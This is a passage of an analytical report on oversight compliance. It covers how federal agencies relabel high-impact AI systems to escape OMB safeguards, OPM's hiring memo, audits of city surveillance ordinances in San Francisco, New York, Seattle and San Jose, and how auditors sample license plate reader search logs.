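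Agencies may have had other reasons for using these routes. ICE may have dropped Hurricane Score because it worked badly, and a general office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot may never have belonged in the high-impact category. But Energy relabeled its two Copilot tools in the month of the deadline and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Agencies have reported almost no waivers. In the fall of 2025, FedScoop found that 17 of 20 agency compliance plans discussed waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. FedScoop's April inquiry found a waiver in use at Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy waived the independent review, although it had labeled the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

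Relabeling is probably more common than seeking a waiver because it is easier. To get a waiver, an agency has to admit that a system is high-impact and explain why one safeguard is unworkable, and it has to do so again every year. An agency that relabels the system writes one explanation and no longer has to apply any of the safeguards. Agencies must also report every waiver to OMB. When they relabel a system, they only have to publish a summary with their justification, and OMB gets the full determination only if it asks.

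### The "principal basis" test

Most relabeling depends on whether the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, since AI is high-impact only if it does. OMB explained in a footnote that agencies can use AI within a sensitive decision process without meeting this test. AI can be high-impact even with a human in the loop, so a human signature does not show that a use falls outside the category. That depends on how much weight staff give to the AI's output, which readers cannot learn from an inventory entry.

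The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one, such as an AI score and an interview. An official who reads it as "the principal basis" would exempt almost any tool that a person also consults.

The earlier rules, in M-24-10, also used the phrase "principal basis" in their definitions, but they were broader because they presumed that AI was risky if it would "control or significantly influence" certain kinds of decisions. OMB's new list of presumed uses covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. The new presumption is nearly circular, because an agency has to decide whether its AI is a principal basis before it knows whether the presumption applies.

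Agencies declared 445 (12.3 percent) of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact. They put another 110 (3.0 percent) in a category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has determined are not. Together, the two groups make up 15.4 percent of the inventory, close to the 16.5 percent that agencies flagged in 2024. Agencies rejected the presumption for about 20 percent of the uses they acknowledged it covered, or more if some of the 445 were not on OMB's list of presumed uses.

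The share of uses declared high-impact fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent in 2025, partly because NASA added hundreds of research uses and declared one use high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9 percent. The number of high-impact uses rose by 94, and Veterans Affairs added 70.

Comparing the same uses in both years avoids this problem, and it suggests that about one in six flagged uses lost its label between the two inventories. Brookings matched uses by agency and name and found that, of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 (15 percent) lost it. Das and colleagues matched a larger set of uses and found that 16 percent lost it. For more than half of the 32 uses that Brookings found, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

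Homeland Security relied on this reasoning most. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact in January and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data". That argument is reasonable if officers choose a person first and use the tool only to find an address, but not if the tool's output determines whom they look for.

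Health and Human Services declared 2 of its 447 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59 percent of the inventory at Veterans Affairs, which also provides health care. Health and Human Services had flagged four uses in 2024, and none of them appears as high-impact in 2025. One of the four helped sort reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care. According to the 2024 entry, the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry lists only extracting data and checking for missing information. The lower label may be right if the department removed the ranking function, but if it changed only the description, the AI may still influence which child gets help first without the required safeguards.

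The 110 don't include every doubtful case, because an agency can also label a use "not high-impact". Health and Human Services gave that label to a planned tool that would do "the first cut at scoring" essays by nursing scholarship applicants. Agriculture declared four high-impact uses in 2025, though its inspector general had found eight in the previous year's inventory that seemed to qualify.

Critics of the test would prefer a simpler one. Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to say whether it is part of the decision process. But the simpler test would cover many harmless tools, such as software that sorts the mail in a benefits office, and staff who had to assess them all might not assess any of them well. An agency could reduce that workload by requiring a short assessment for every tool in a decision process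 and a full one only where errors would do serious harm.

### The August 2026 hiring memo

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor 2026), an August 27 memo by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explains how OPM applies the high-impact test to hiring. It lists four kinds of AI use as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. Evaluation support includes screening résumés against minimum qualifications, although OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

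Under Kupor's memo, an AI summary is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the decision from them. If officials merely approve what the AI produced, or write a rationale that repeats the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact even though a human makes the final decision. The same applies to a candidate score that nobody can trace to the applicant's answers and the scoring plan. Agencies remain responsible for their own determinations, and Kupor's views are not official OMB rulings, though OPM consulted OMB.

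The case for the memo concerns hiring delays and staff incentives. Starr, writing as OPM's chief information officer in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, argued that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes an average of 87 days, against a target of 80. A human resources employee who tries AI risks blame if something goes wrong, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. On this view, a clear way to give hiring tools a lower label lets agencies use AI to highlight the relevant lines of a résumé. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that criticizes narrow labeling, told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step.

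Anex-Ries objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being the formal basis of the decision. An applicant may be rejected because the tool's summary omitted a qualification, even though a human made the final decision. Kupor acknowledges that agencies could still use tools labeled high-impact, but they would have to test them first and monitor them afterwards.

The disagreement is over whether officials will do the independent review that the lower label depends on. If 400 people apply for a job and a careful review takes ten minutes each, reading every file takes about 67 hours. An official who spends one minute on each AI summary finishes in under seven hours, but then the decisions are based on the summaries. Starr argues that AI could shorten each review by pointing officials to the right page, without replacing their judgment. But the larger the time savings an agency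 reports, the less likely it is that its officials are reading the files.

Staff shortages make careful review harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had described human involvement as untenable. A short-staffed agency could still copy the fill-in-the-blank sample wording in Kupor's appendix to explain why a use is not high-impact.

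Kupor does require agencies to keep each hiring action auditable, and they can use the lower label for résumé screening only if they sample the AI's results for accuracy. Agencies that adopt the optional model wording also commit to reconsidering a label if audits show that the human review is not working. An agency could test this review by giving officials a random sample of applications without the AI's output and comparing their decisions with the original ones. If the decisions often differ, the AI was probably deciding more than the label indicates.

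## City audits of surveillance ordinances

Most surveillance ordinances require elected officials to approve each tool, so an auditor can compare what a city uses with what its council or board approved. Federal agencies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves which of their AI tools need safeguards. Few cities seem to have had an independent office audit their compliance. San Francisco, New York and Seattle have published such audits, and San Francisco's is the most informative because it covers the whole city government.

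### How San Francisco's auditors tested the law

*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, an October 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, examined how well departments had followed the city's 2019 surveillance ordinance. The Controller is the city's chief financial officer and auditor. In the first of two main tests, the auditors picked 11 of the 22 departments that had an approved use policy and checked whether each had followed the approval procedure for one technology. In the second, they picked 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021 and checked each department's annual reports for one technology.

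Both were convenience samples, which auditors choose because they are easy to study, so the results can't be generalized to the rest of the city. They also included only departments that had already had a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature.

Most of the 11 departments had skipped some step in the approval procedure. The auditors did not say how many, so between zero and five may have complied fully. They considered these breaches harmless because the ordinary legislative process already puts each proposed policy on the Board's website and allows at least 30 days before the vote. But they also wrote that late or missing posts on departments' websites deprived people of a chance to comment. Both can be true if residents look for police policies on the police website rather than the Board's.

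The audits mainly tested whether departments filed the required documents and, to a lesser extent, whether those documents were accurate. San Francisco requires its Controller to audit departments' use of surveillance technology every year and to review whether they follow their policies. The methods listed in the 2025 audit do not include examining search logs or footage, so it provides almost no evidence of how departments used the technology. The Controller also appears to have published only two audits in the first six fiscal years of the requirement. *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2021) announced the earlier one, whose recommendations included changes meant to make inventories more accurate.

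### Thirty-one technologies without a policy

San Francisco departments had until December 27, 2019, to propose a use policy for every surveillance technology they already owned. The city's Committee on Information Technology gave them another 90 days and then stopped granting formal extensions. The Board of Supervisors did not adopt its first policy until July 2021.

The San Francisco Controller's Office found that 31 technologies that predated the law still had no approved policy. The police had 22 of them, including GPS tracking devices and reconnaissance robots. The auditors took these figures from the committee's inventories, not from samples, so they omit any technology that departments failed to list.

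The committee blamed a lack of staff, the need for legal review and the pandemic. These are plausible reasons for missing the deadline by a year or two, but they are less convincing after more than five years, especially since most other departments got their policies approved.

San Francisco lets departments keep using older equipment in the meantime, so the only breach was the failure to propose the policies on time. A department that delays its proposal therefore keeps its equipment and avoids both restrictions on using it and the risk of a refusal. In 2024, the advocacy group Secure Justice took legal action over the missing police policies.

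### Why 53 out of 84 is not a compliance rate

The auditors also credited the city with 53 approved use policies as of August 2024. Because one policy can cover many technologies, this figure can't be combined with the 31 technologies that lack an approved policy to calculate a compliance rate.

San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) counts technologies throughout. As of March 1, 2026, 58 policies covered 93 technologies:

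| Status | Technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a policy the Board approved | 93 | 66% |
| Draft policy reviewed by the city's privacy advisory board | 10 | 7% |
| In a police pilot | 1 | 1% |
| In use without a policy | 37 | 26% |
| Total | 141 | 100% |

The 66 percent is a better figure, but it combines very different kinds of entries. About 30 of the 93 approved entries are social media tools such as Hootsuite, which the Board seems to have approved for many departments in a single policy in December 2023. The 37 without a policy include the city's public Wi-Fi network, which the committee counted once for each of the eight departments that use it.

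The committee's lists also show which department owns each technology. The police have approved policies for 3 of their 33 entries, or 9 percent: license plate readers, the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system and cameras that belong to other organizations. They use another 26 without a policy, have draft policies for three and are piloting one. All other departments combined have approved policies for 90 of 108 entries, or 83 percent. The committee did not itemize two of the technologies covered by draft policies, so both rates could be off by a point or two.

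Even the 9 percent depends on how finely the committee divides the list. Ten of the 26 police entries are cameras, including an under-door camera, a pole camera and two kinds of under-vehicle camera. Approving one policy for all ten would raise the police rate to 39 percent and require fairly little paperwork, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

Departments cause only part of the delay. The Board approved no policies between September 2025 and March 2026. The Adult Probation Department's draft policies for ankle bracelets went through the advisory board in October 2022 and were still waiting more than three years later. Most of the technologies with draft policies are probably in use too, so the share operating without an approved policy is likely closer to a third than to 26 percent.

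The backlog also grew slightly. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) listed 35 technologies that had not reached the draft review stage, 24 of which had made no progress. By March, 37 were in use without a policy, although the committee wrote that all of them predated the 2019 law. The two additions are phone forensics programs from Cellebrite. Staff may have moved them from the group covered by a draft policy on phone data extraction, but the committee did not explain the change.

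### Reports on time, some with little in them

Departments submitted the annual reports for all 12 sampled technologies on time. The reports were supposed to help the Board judge whether each technology was worth its cost and the risk to privacy. The Fire Department gave no details of any flight in its report on its drones and wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The homelessness department reported that its security cameras had been effective but offered no data.

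The auditors said the quality of "some" reports was poor without giving a number, so readers know that all 12 reports existed but not how many were useful. The Fire Department's sentence could well be true, but neither the Board nor the public could check it.

The on-time rate was lower for reports on emergency use, which are due within 60 days. The police filed four of six on time. The department said one was 8 days late because it was the first such report and staff took extra care with it. Another was 45 days late because staff were unsure whether the law covered the incident.

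These are reasonable excuses, and six reports are too few to say much about the department's habits. The larger problem is that the denominator includes only emergency uses that someone reported. The city has no central record of these uses, and departments don't have to post their reports online. The auditors reviewed the reports they found on departments' websites, and only the San Francisco Police Department had posted any. They cover the civil unrest of May 2020 and several joint operations involving drones. If another department flew a drone in an emergency and didn't report it, the audit would not count the missing report as late.

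Oversight of complaints also depends on self-reporting. A department investigates complaints that it broke the ordinance and describes any corrective measures in its own report. If the department omits a complaint, the Board cannot find it elsewhere in the city's records.

### Exemptions and the denominator

The San Francisco District Attorney has 26 surveillance technologies exempt from the ordinance, and the Sheriff has 22. Both are county offices under California law, which bars cities from obstructing their investigations. To be exempt, each only had to send a letter explaining that compliance would interfere with its work. Both said disclosure could teach criminals how to avoid detection. The exempt technologies at both offices include face recognition software.

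Adding these 48 technologies to the committee's list would lower the share with an approved policy from 66 percent to about 49 percent. The exemption depends on who owns the technology, not how risky it is, so a GPS ankle monitor needs a use policy if the Adult Probation Department runs it but not if the Sheriff does.

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police use body cameras, public safety cameras, and drones (including those with face recognition) in vehicle pursuits without a Board-approved policy. The police may also try any new surveillance technology for a year before proposing a policy, then keep using it until the Board decides. As of March 2026, the department was using this rule to pilot AI that analyzes video.

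Supporters wanted to free the police from paperwork. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) reports that the police credit drones and cameras with helping to cut crime by 25 percent the year before, while privacy advocates worry about how the data could be used. The drop in crime does not show whether writing a use policy would have hindered the police.

Exempting police equipment from a surveillance ordinance can raise a city's compliance rate without anyone writing a policy, just as relabeling AI systems can for a federal agency. The police keep using the equipment as before, and the public knows less about it.

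Changing a deadline or a reporting duty also makes compliance hard to compare over time, because departments are measured against different rules before and after the change. In December 2024, the Board replaced the annual report for each technology with one combined report per department every two years. A department with ten technologies previously had to file 20 reports over two years and now has to file one. The Board also dropped some of the approval steps that departments had been skipping. These changes may be sensible, since the old steps duplicated other work and some of the old reports were nearly worthless.

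### San Jose's risk tiers

The auditors' main complaint was that San Francisco applies the same procedure to every technology that isn't exempt. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same process as a drone. They preferred the approach in San Jose, where a Digital Privacy Office sorts each proposed use by its purpose, the sensitivity of the data, and whether people have notice and give consent:

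| Risk | What San Jose requires before approval |
|---|---|
| Low | Usually a brief review, with no use plan |
| Middle | A use plan, which the office may post for public comment |
| High | A use plan, public comment, community outreach and review by the City Council |

San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI. San Francisco had one full-time employee administering its ordinance and no extra money for it.

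For its 2023 reports on license plate readers and gunshot detection, San Jose's privacy office reviewed access logs and checked whether the police had followed their use plans.

The gunshot report also included useful figures on false alerts. From late February to early July 2023, 42 of the system's 129 alerts (33 percent) were false. From then until the end of the year, 9 of 141 (6 percent) were false. City officials could see from these figures that the system had improved, but not how many real gunshots it missed. San Francisco's equivalent report gave only the number of alerts.

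This favorable account of San Jose comes mostly from the city. San Francisco's auditors read San Jose's handbook and reports and interviewed its privacy staff, but did not test whether San Jose follows its own rules. A tiered system also creates an incentive to put a technology in a lower tier, as some federal agencies may have done by relabeling their high-impact AI. The system works only if the office that assigns the tiers can overrule the police.

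The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation to amend the law to allow risk tiers. It replied that the Committee on Information Technology had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, but that the city treated all surveillance technologies as having risk for the sake of consistency. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested and plan to revisit the amended law in a future audit.

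The City Administrator, whose office oversees the committee, accepted the other five recommendations. One was closed in September 2025, when the office assigned the committee to write standards for departments. The office promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough staff to monitor compliance, and to tell departments by September 2026 what a useful report should contain.

### New York's policies that nobody could audit

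New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 applies only to the police department and is easier to comply with than San Francisco's ordinance. The police must publish a use policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments, but the City Council does not vote on the policies. The law also requires the inspector general for the police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, to audit every year whether the police follow their policies.

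The police published draft policies in January 2021 and final ones that April. *Above the Law?* (Manis and Cahn, 2021) compared the two for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group. The public had sent hundreds of comments, and Amnesty International reportedly sent another 7,000 on face recognition alone, but most changes were trivial. For most technologies, the police expanded the rules of use only by adding that staff could use them "for legitimate law enforcement purposes". Only two of the final policies named a vendor.

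Manis and Cahn also compared New York with other cities, which is rare. Seattle's police named the makes and models of their equipment, Berkeley's set specific retention periods for body camera footage, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, named the outside organizations that received its data. These examples show that New York could have disclosed more without much difficulty, but not that the other cities comply better overall, because Manis and Cahn picked points on which New York did worse and did not score every city on every requirement. No academic study appears to have measured compliance across these cities.

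The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) found that the police had "largely complied" with the duty to issue policies. But the policies were so generic that the inspector general could not do the audit the law required to check whether the police followed them. If a policy lets the police share data with unnamed agencies and keep it for as long as the law allows, an auditor can hardly find a violation.

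Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the law. It required the police to disclose any disparate impact of the "impact and use policy" on protected groups, such as racial minorities, but not of the technology itself. The police could comply by writing that their policy did not discriminate, even if the face recognition software made more mistakes with Black faces. Only 5 of the 36 policies addressed the effects of the technology.

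The inspector general and the police also disagreed over whether one policy could cover several technologies. The police grouped similar tools under one policy, which let them add a new tool and start using it without the 90 days' notice the law required. The inspector general argued that this defeated the purpose of the law.

That dispute continued over five tools that the police introduced in 2023, including a robot dog called Digidog and a device that fires a GPS tracker at a moving car. The police added to existing policies instead of issuing new ones. City & State New York (2024) reported that the police had earlier defended such tools as only "enhancements" of technologies already covered. The inspector general agreed that four of the five were enhancements but found that the policy additions lacked required information, and concluded that Digidog needed its own policy. The compliance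 rate was therefore 100 percent on the police department's reading and zero on the inspector general's. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025), the police accepted five of the seven resulting recommendations and rejected two that went beyond the law's explicit requirements.

In December 2024, the inspector general compared the police's drone policy with their use of drones, which had grown considerably. amNewYork reported that the inspector general found the police had expanded the program without following the proper supervision or chain of command. The published policy said one technical unit operated the drones, but other units were flying them independently. The policy also left out some of what the drones could do.

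### What changed after the council rewrote the law

At a City Council hearing in February 2025, Michael Gerber testified for the police that the department had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times since 2020, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025). Despite this good filing record, the Council decided that the filing requirements were too weak. New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025) describes the new duties, which include naming every outside organization that receives surveillance data and tracking each time the police share it with another government body. The Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* requires a face recognition policy and regular audits of whether the police follow it.

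The police rewrote all their policies by February 4, 2026. New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) gives the status of the inspector general's recommendations on the POST Act:

| Report | Recommendations | Implemented | Partly implemented | Accepted, not yet done | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| May 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
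| December 2024 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 32 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The police have now at least partly accepted or carried out eight or more of the 2022 recommendations that they had rejected. A change in the law persuaded them after three years of recommendations had not. The case suggests that attentive lawmakers can sometimes solve a compliance problem by rewriting a vague duty as a specific one.

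Most of the 18 completed recommendations concern what the documents contain. One of the four recommendations that the police still reject asked them to track how they use their technologies and make sure that use matches the policies. The face recognition audits and the system for tracking data sharing were not yet finished. The inspector general appears to have published no general POST Act audit in 2025, although the law calls for one every year.

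The inspector general did publish a closer look at one database that year, the police department's list of suspected gang members. People on the list are supposed to be reviewed at set intervals, but the inspector general found a coding error that may have left some people added at age 16 or 17 without a review for more than two years. The error was in the software, so reading the use policy would not have revealed it. The police accepted all 13 of the report's recommendations.

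### Seattle's yearly reviews

Seattle divides the work between two independent offices. The City Auditor reviews non-police surveillance technology every year, according to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *2024 Annual Report*. The Seattle Office of Inspector General reviews police technology, including how often the police use it, how they share and protect data, the effects on civil liberties, complaints and internal audits, and costs. On paper, this is the most complete of the three systems because it requires regular evidence about use as well as documents.

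In September 2024, Seattle's technology department removed 16 technologies from the city's list of surveillance technologies, leaving 12. Some were obsolete, and others did not meet the city's definition of surveillance technology. The City Auditor's *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper and Alderson, 2024), published two weeks later, noted that several technologies no longer counted, including the Fire Department's dispatch system and its cameras for hazardous materials scenes.

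In the *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, Bland and Thakorlal (2025) had only one technology to examine, the Seattle Transportation Department's traffic cameras, and made eight recommendations. The city had carried out two of them by December 2025, according to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Status Report on Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations as of December 2025*.

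Some of the removals from the list were probably right, since few people would call a fire dispatch system surveillance. Seattle also does more to explain such decisions than many federal agencies do when they relabel an AI system. Its chief technology officer must publish a quarterly report on which new technologies count as surveillance and why. The City of Seattle's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* lists two technologies that count as surveillance, one of them exempt. Still, the chief technology officer works for the same government that wants to use the tools, and the auditors can review only what is on the list.

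Choosing an auditor can also cause disputes. In March 2026, Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson announced a partial expansion of police cameras and proposed an audit by the Policing Project at New York University's law school. South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* (2026) reports that critics objected to the group's funders and track record. An outside organization might have more expertise than a city office, but the city chooses it, and it has no standing duty to repeat the audit every year.

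### Cities that mostly report on themselves

The cities with published audits are a biased sample. A city that requires and funds an audit usually has some officials who take the subject seriously, so other cities may comply less well. But audited cities can also look worse, because only they have a published list of failures. For example, San Francisco's 31 missing policies do not show whether it complies better or worse than Oakland, because no comparable independent audit of Oakland's ordinance seems to exist. Austin's auditors have examined license plate readers, but that audit covers only one technology.

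San Diego modeled its ordinance on Oakland's and ran into trouble early. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022) reported that departments had listed about 400 technologies that might be covered, more than half of them at the police department. The list included duplicates and tools such as Zoom. The proposed law gave the city one year to get all existing technology approved, and the budget had one position for compliance. Approving 400 technologies in a year would have required about 33 approvals a month, each with a use policy, an impact report and a community meeting in every affected council district.

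Privacy advocates told KPBS that the San Diego Police Department's disclosure page was mostly empty until June 2023, when the department posted dozens of use policies (*SDPD publishes trove of details on its inventory of surveillance equipment*, 2023). The city's staff guide to the process, *TRUST Ordinances Compliance Guide* (2026), is labeled version 1.0 and dated March 2026, more than three years after the Council passed the law. The police must also report each year on their own use of the technology. The introduction to the department's *2025 Annual Surveillance Report* says the report will describe how the department uses these tools "responsibly", but an audit would need to establish whether it does.

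Self-reports can still reveal what agencies did when the law requires specific facts. Berkeley's police have 52 license plate cameras. American Community Media reports that a city surveillance report in 2025 disclosed three statewide searches covering Berkeley's data that mentioned federal immigration agencies. It says the police then limited outside access. Someone can check the number of searches against the logs, unlike an assurance that the cameras were used according to policy.

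Where no auditor checks compliance, residents may have to enforce the ordinance themselves, and their chances of doing so vary by jurisdiction. San Diego's proposed ordinance let a person who won in court collect at least $1,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever was more, plus legal fees. Berkeley capped legal fees at $15,000 and Santa Clara County at $7,500, and the county paid them only if its employees had acted arbitrarily. Under Santa Clara's cap, a lawyer who spent 200 hours on a case would earn less than $40 an hour, so a resident there would probably need an advocacy group to take the case for free.

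## Usage logs and training records

Most of the city audits tested documents, though San Jose's privacy office also read access logs. A license plate reader system typically logs every search, with the user, the time and the reason the user gave. Of the routine records, these logs come closest to showing what staff did, because software records most of each entry during the search, while officials write annual reports months later, knowing that the council will read them.

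A license plate camera records a scan each time a car passes, and an officer makes a search by looking up a plate or a place in the stored scans. The denominator of a compliance rate for searches is the number of searches, but cities often advertise the number of scans, which is far larger.

### How a log audit works

An auditor should start from the complete log, since a department that picked the entries could leave out the bad ones. The audit then has four steps:

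1. Draw a random sample of searches from the period.
2. Match each search to a case file, a dispatch record or some other document that the officer did not create for the log.
3. Compare the stated reason with the policy, which might allow searches for stolen cars and forbid them for immigration enforcement.
4. Count the searches that fail, and count separately those that nobody can match to anything.

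Sampling reduces the work of checking usage logs. Chicago police ran more than 23,000 searches on Flock Safety's license plate reader system in three months, according to *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD's Flock database access* (Kwon, 2026). At five minutes a search, checking them all would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Checking 400 would take about 33 hours.

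If a department runs 100,000 searches in a year and an auditor samples 400 and passes 392, the compliance rate is 98 percent. That still implies about 2,000 improper searches. With a sample of that size, the true number could plausibly be between 1,000 and 4,000.

The compliance rate also depends on what the auditor accepts as a reason. Suppose that 120 of the 392 passing searches have no case number and give only the word "investigation". They pass if the policy requires only a reason, even though any search could be called an investigation. If the auditor accepts only searches that match a case, 272 of the 400 pass, and the rate drops from 98 percent to 68 percent.

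A random sample is also a poor way to find rare, serious abuse. If officers ran 50 of the 100,000 searches to track former partners, a sample of 400 would miss all 50 about four times out of five. To find such searches, an auditor has to look for suspicious patterns, such as one officer searching the same plate for months, or searches for cars owned by the department's staff.

The second pattern led to criminal charges in Waukegan, Illinois. Police there found numerous searches of vehicles registered to department employees and people associated with them, according to *Flock coverage roundup* (Miller, 2026). Investigators then checked one officer's use of two other law enforcement databases, and in October 2026 prosecutors charged the officer with five counts of official misconduct.

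### Austin's missing compliance rate

Austin let its police restart license plate readers in March 2024 for a one-year trial with strict limits. The police had to delete records after seven days and could make stops or arrests from the data only for certain crimes. Their Risk Management Unit audited the program every quarter, and the City Auditor then audited those audits. Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers March to December 2024:

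| What the auditors examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | About 75 million, by police estimate | Auditors could verify 11 million |
| Matches with lists of wanted vehicles | 13,122 | Police reported no incorrect or unjustified stops |
| Forms that officers filled in after stops | 286, all of which auditors read | No incorrect or unjustified stops |
| Requests to add a plate to the police's own list | 27 | Police approved 20 |
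| Requests from outside agencies for data | 3 | Police granted all 3 |
| Searches by officers | Not given | "Some instances" with no case number or reason |

The auditors could not verify most of the scans. Flock deletes the data after seven days, which protects drivers' privacy, but police staff had not always downloaded it in time. The resulting gaps in the data ranged from half a day to several weeks. The police said Flock had told them it would keep the data for 30 days.

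The stop forms are evidence of officers' conduct, and reading all 286 is better than sampling them. But the officer who made each stop wrote its justification, and any stop without a form would be missing. The forms also cover only what officers did after an alert, so they do not show whether officers had good reasons for looking up plates themselves.

The auditors gave neither a sample size nor a compliance rate on that question. They noted that the police reviewed officers' searches when staff had time, with no set method or schedule. The police replied in writing that their own audits had found "a high degree of compliance".

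Two weeks after the auditors presented the report, Assistant Chief Sheldon Askew emailed the missing figures to council aides. The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program* reports the share of searches with neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason:

| Quarter | Searches with neither |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | More than 20% |
| July to September 2024 | 11% |
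| October to December 2024 | 16% |
| January to March 2025 | More than 20% |

At best, 89 percent of searches in a quarter had the documentation. The audit period included the first three quarters, so the council could have had these figures before its hearing. The police did not say how many searches officers ran each quarter, so nobody can calculate an overall rate.

Some undocumented searches may have been proper, such as searches for stolen cars in which officers skipped the box. But the police refused to tell council offices or the City Auditor why officers had run these searches, arguing that the information could harm active investigations. The auditors wrote that the department's general order required a case number, while Askew wrote that neither the order nor the council's resolution did. If the auditors are right, the failure rate is at least as high as these figures and probably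 higher, since a search with a clear reason but no case number would also fail.

The police record of data sharing also had problems. The Risk Management Unit learned of the three requests from outside agencies only late in the audit. Askew told a council committee there had been eight requests, according to Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot* (2025).

The auditors were more worried about the contract with Flock. It gave the company a perpetual right to use "Aggregated Data", meaning scans stripped of personal information, but did not define personal information. Flock might therefore keep parts of the data beyond seven days and give them to other police forces for purposes the council had banned, such as immigration enforcement. The Chronicle reports that the police knew about this language when the city signed and considered it acceptable.

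Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025) reports that the city manager withdrew the proposal to renew the program before the council could vote on it in June 2025. The program ended that month. The search figures probably contributed, but residents' fear of immigration enforcement was at least as important.

Austin may well have been better than average. The City Auditor compared it with six other cities and found that Austin audited its license plate reader program most often, trained officers most often and kept data for the shortest time. Dallas and San Antonio did not audit their programs at all.

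### Unread logs in California

Since 2016, California has required police to have a license plate reader policy that describes how they will monitor the system. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs in detail and found that none of the four had audited its staff's searches. The Los Angeles police had no license plate reader policy, although 13,000 of their staff had access to the data.

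The four agencies had search logs, and the state auditors analyzed about 80,000 of the records to learn the age of the images officers wanted. None of the agencies had checked whether the searches were proper, so none could say whether anybody had misused the system.

The auditors also surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments. Of those using license plate readers, 96 percent said they had a policy. All four agencies that the auditors visited had no policy or an incomplete one, which suggests that the 96 percent figure is a poor measure of whether policies met the law.

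The agencies controlled sharing just as loosely. Sacramento had approved 1,119 outside entities to see its images, Fresno 982 and Marin 554. All three shared with an account called the Missouri Police Chiefs Association, a professional body rather than a public agency. The vendor said the account's real user was the Missouri State Highway Patrol, which none of the three agencies had known. Marin had also approved three ICE offices in 2014. Its current administrator missed them when checking the list in 2018 because the vendor's software hid inactive accounts.

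Some of this improved after the state audit. Fresno ran its first audit of searches in June 2021, and the California State Auditor marked that recommendation as fully implemented. Fresno reported the date and the rule it had followed, but not how many searches failed. According to the State Auditor, the Los Angeles police issued an order in December 2020 covering access records and periodic audits.

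California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses* lists two 2021 bills that would have had the state Department of Justice write a model policy, and both died. McAndrew (2025) told San Diego's privacy board in *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements* that, in June 2025, the city's police were still working out how to match their license plate reader policy more closely to the 2016 law and improve their audits.

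Minnesota requires an audit of police license plate readers every two years, and cities send the results to the legislature. *Automated License Plate Reader Biennial Audit* (2025), by LOGIS, an IT consortium of local governments, found St. Paul's police compliant. The auditors checked the first requirement, on limits to data collection and use, by reading the department's policy and viewing a screenshot, supplied by the department, of one plate record. With so little evidence, even a regular audit required by law can reveal little about how police use the data.

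### Outside searches of Illinois data

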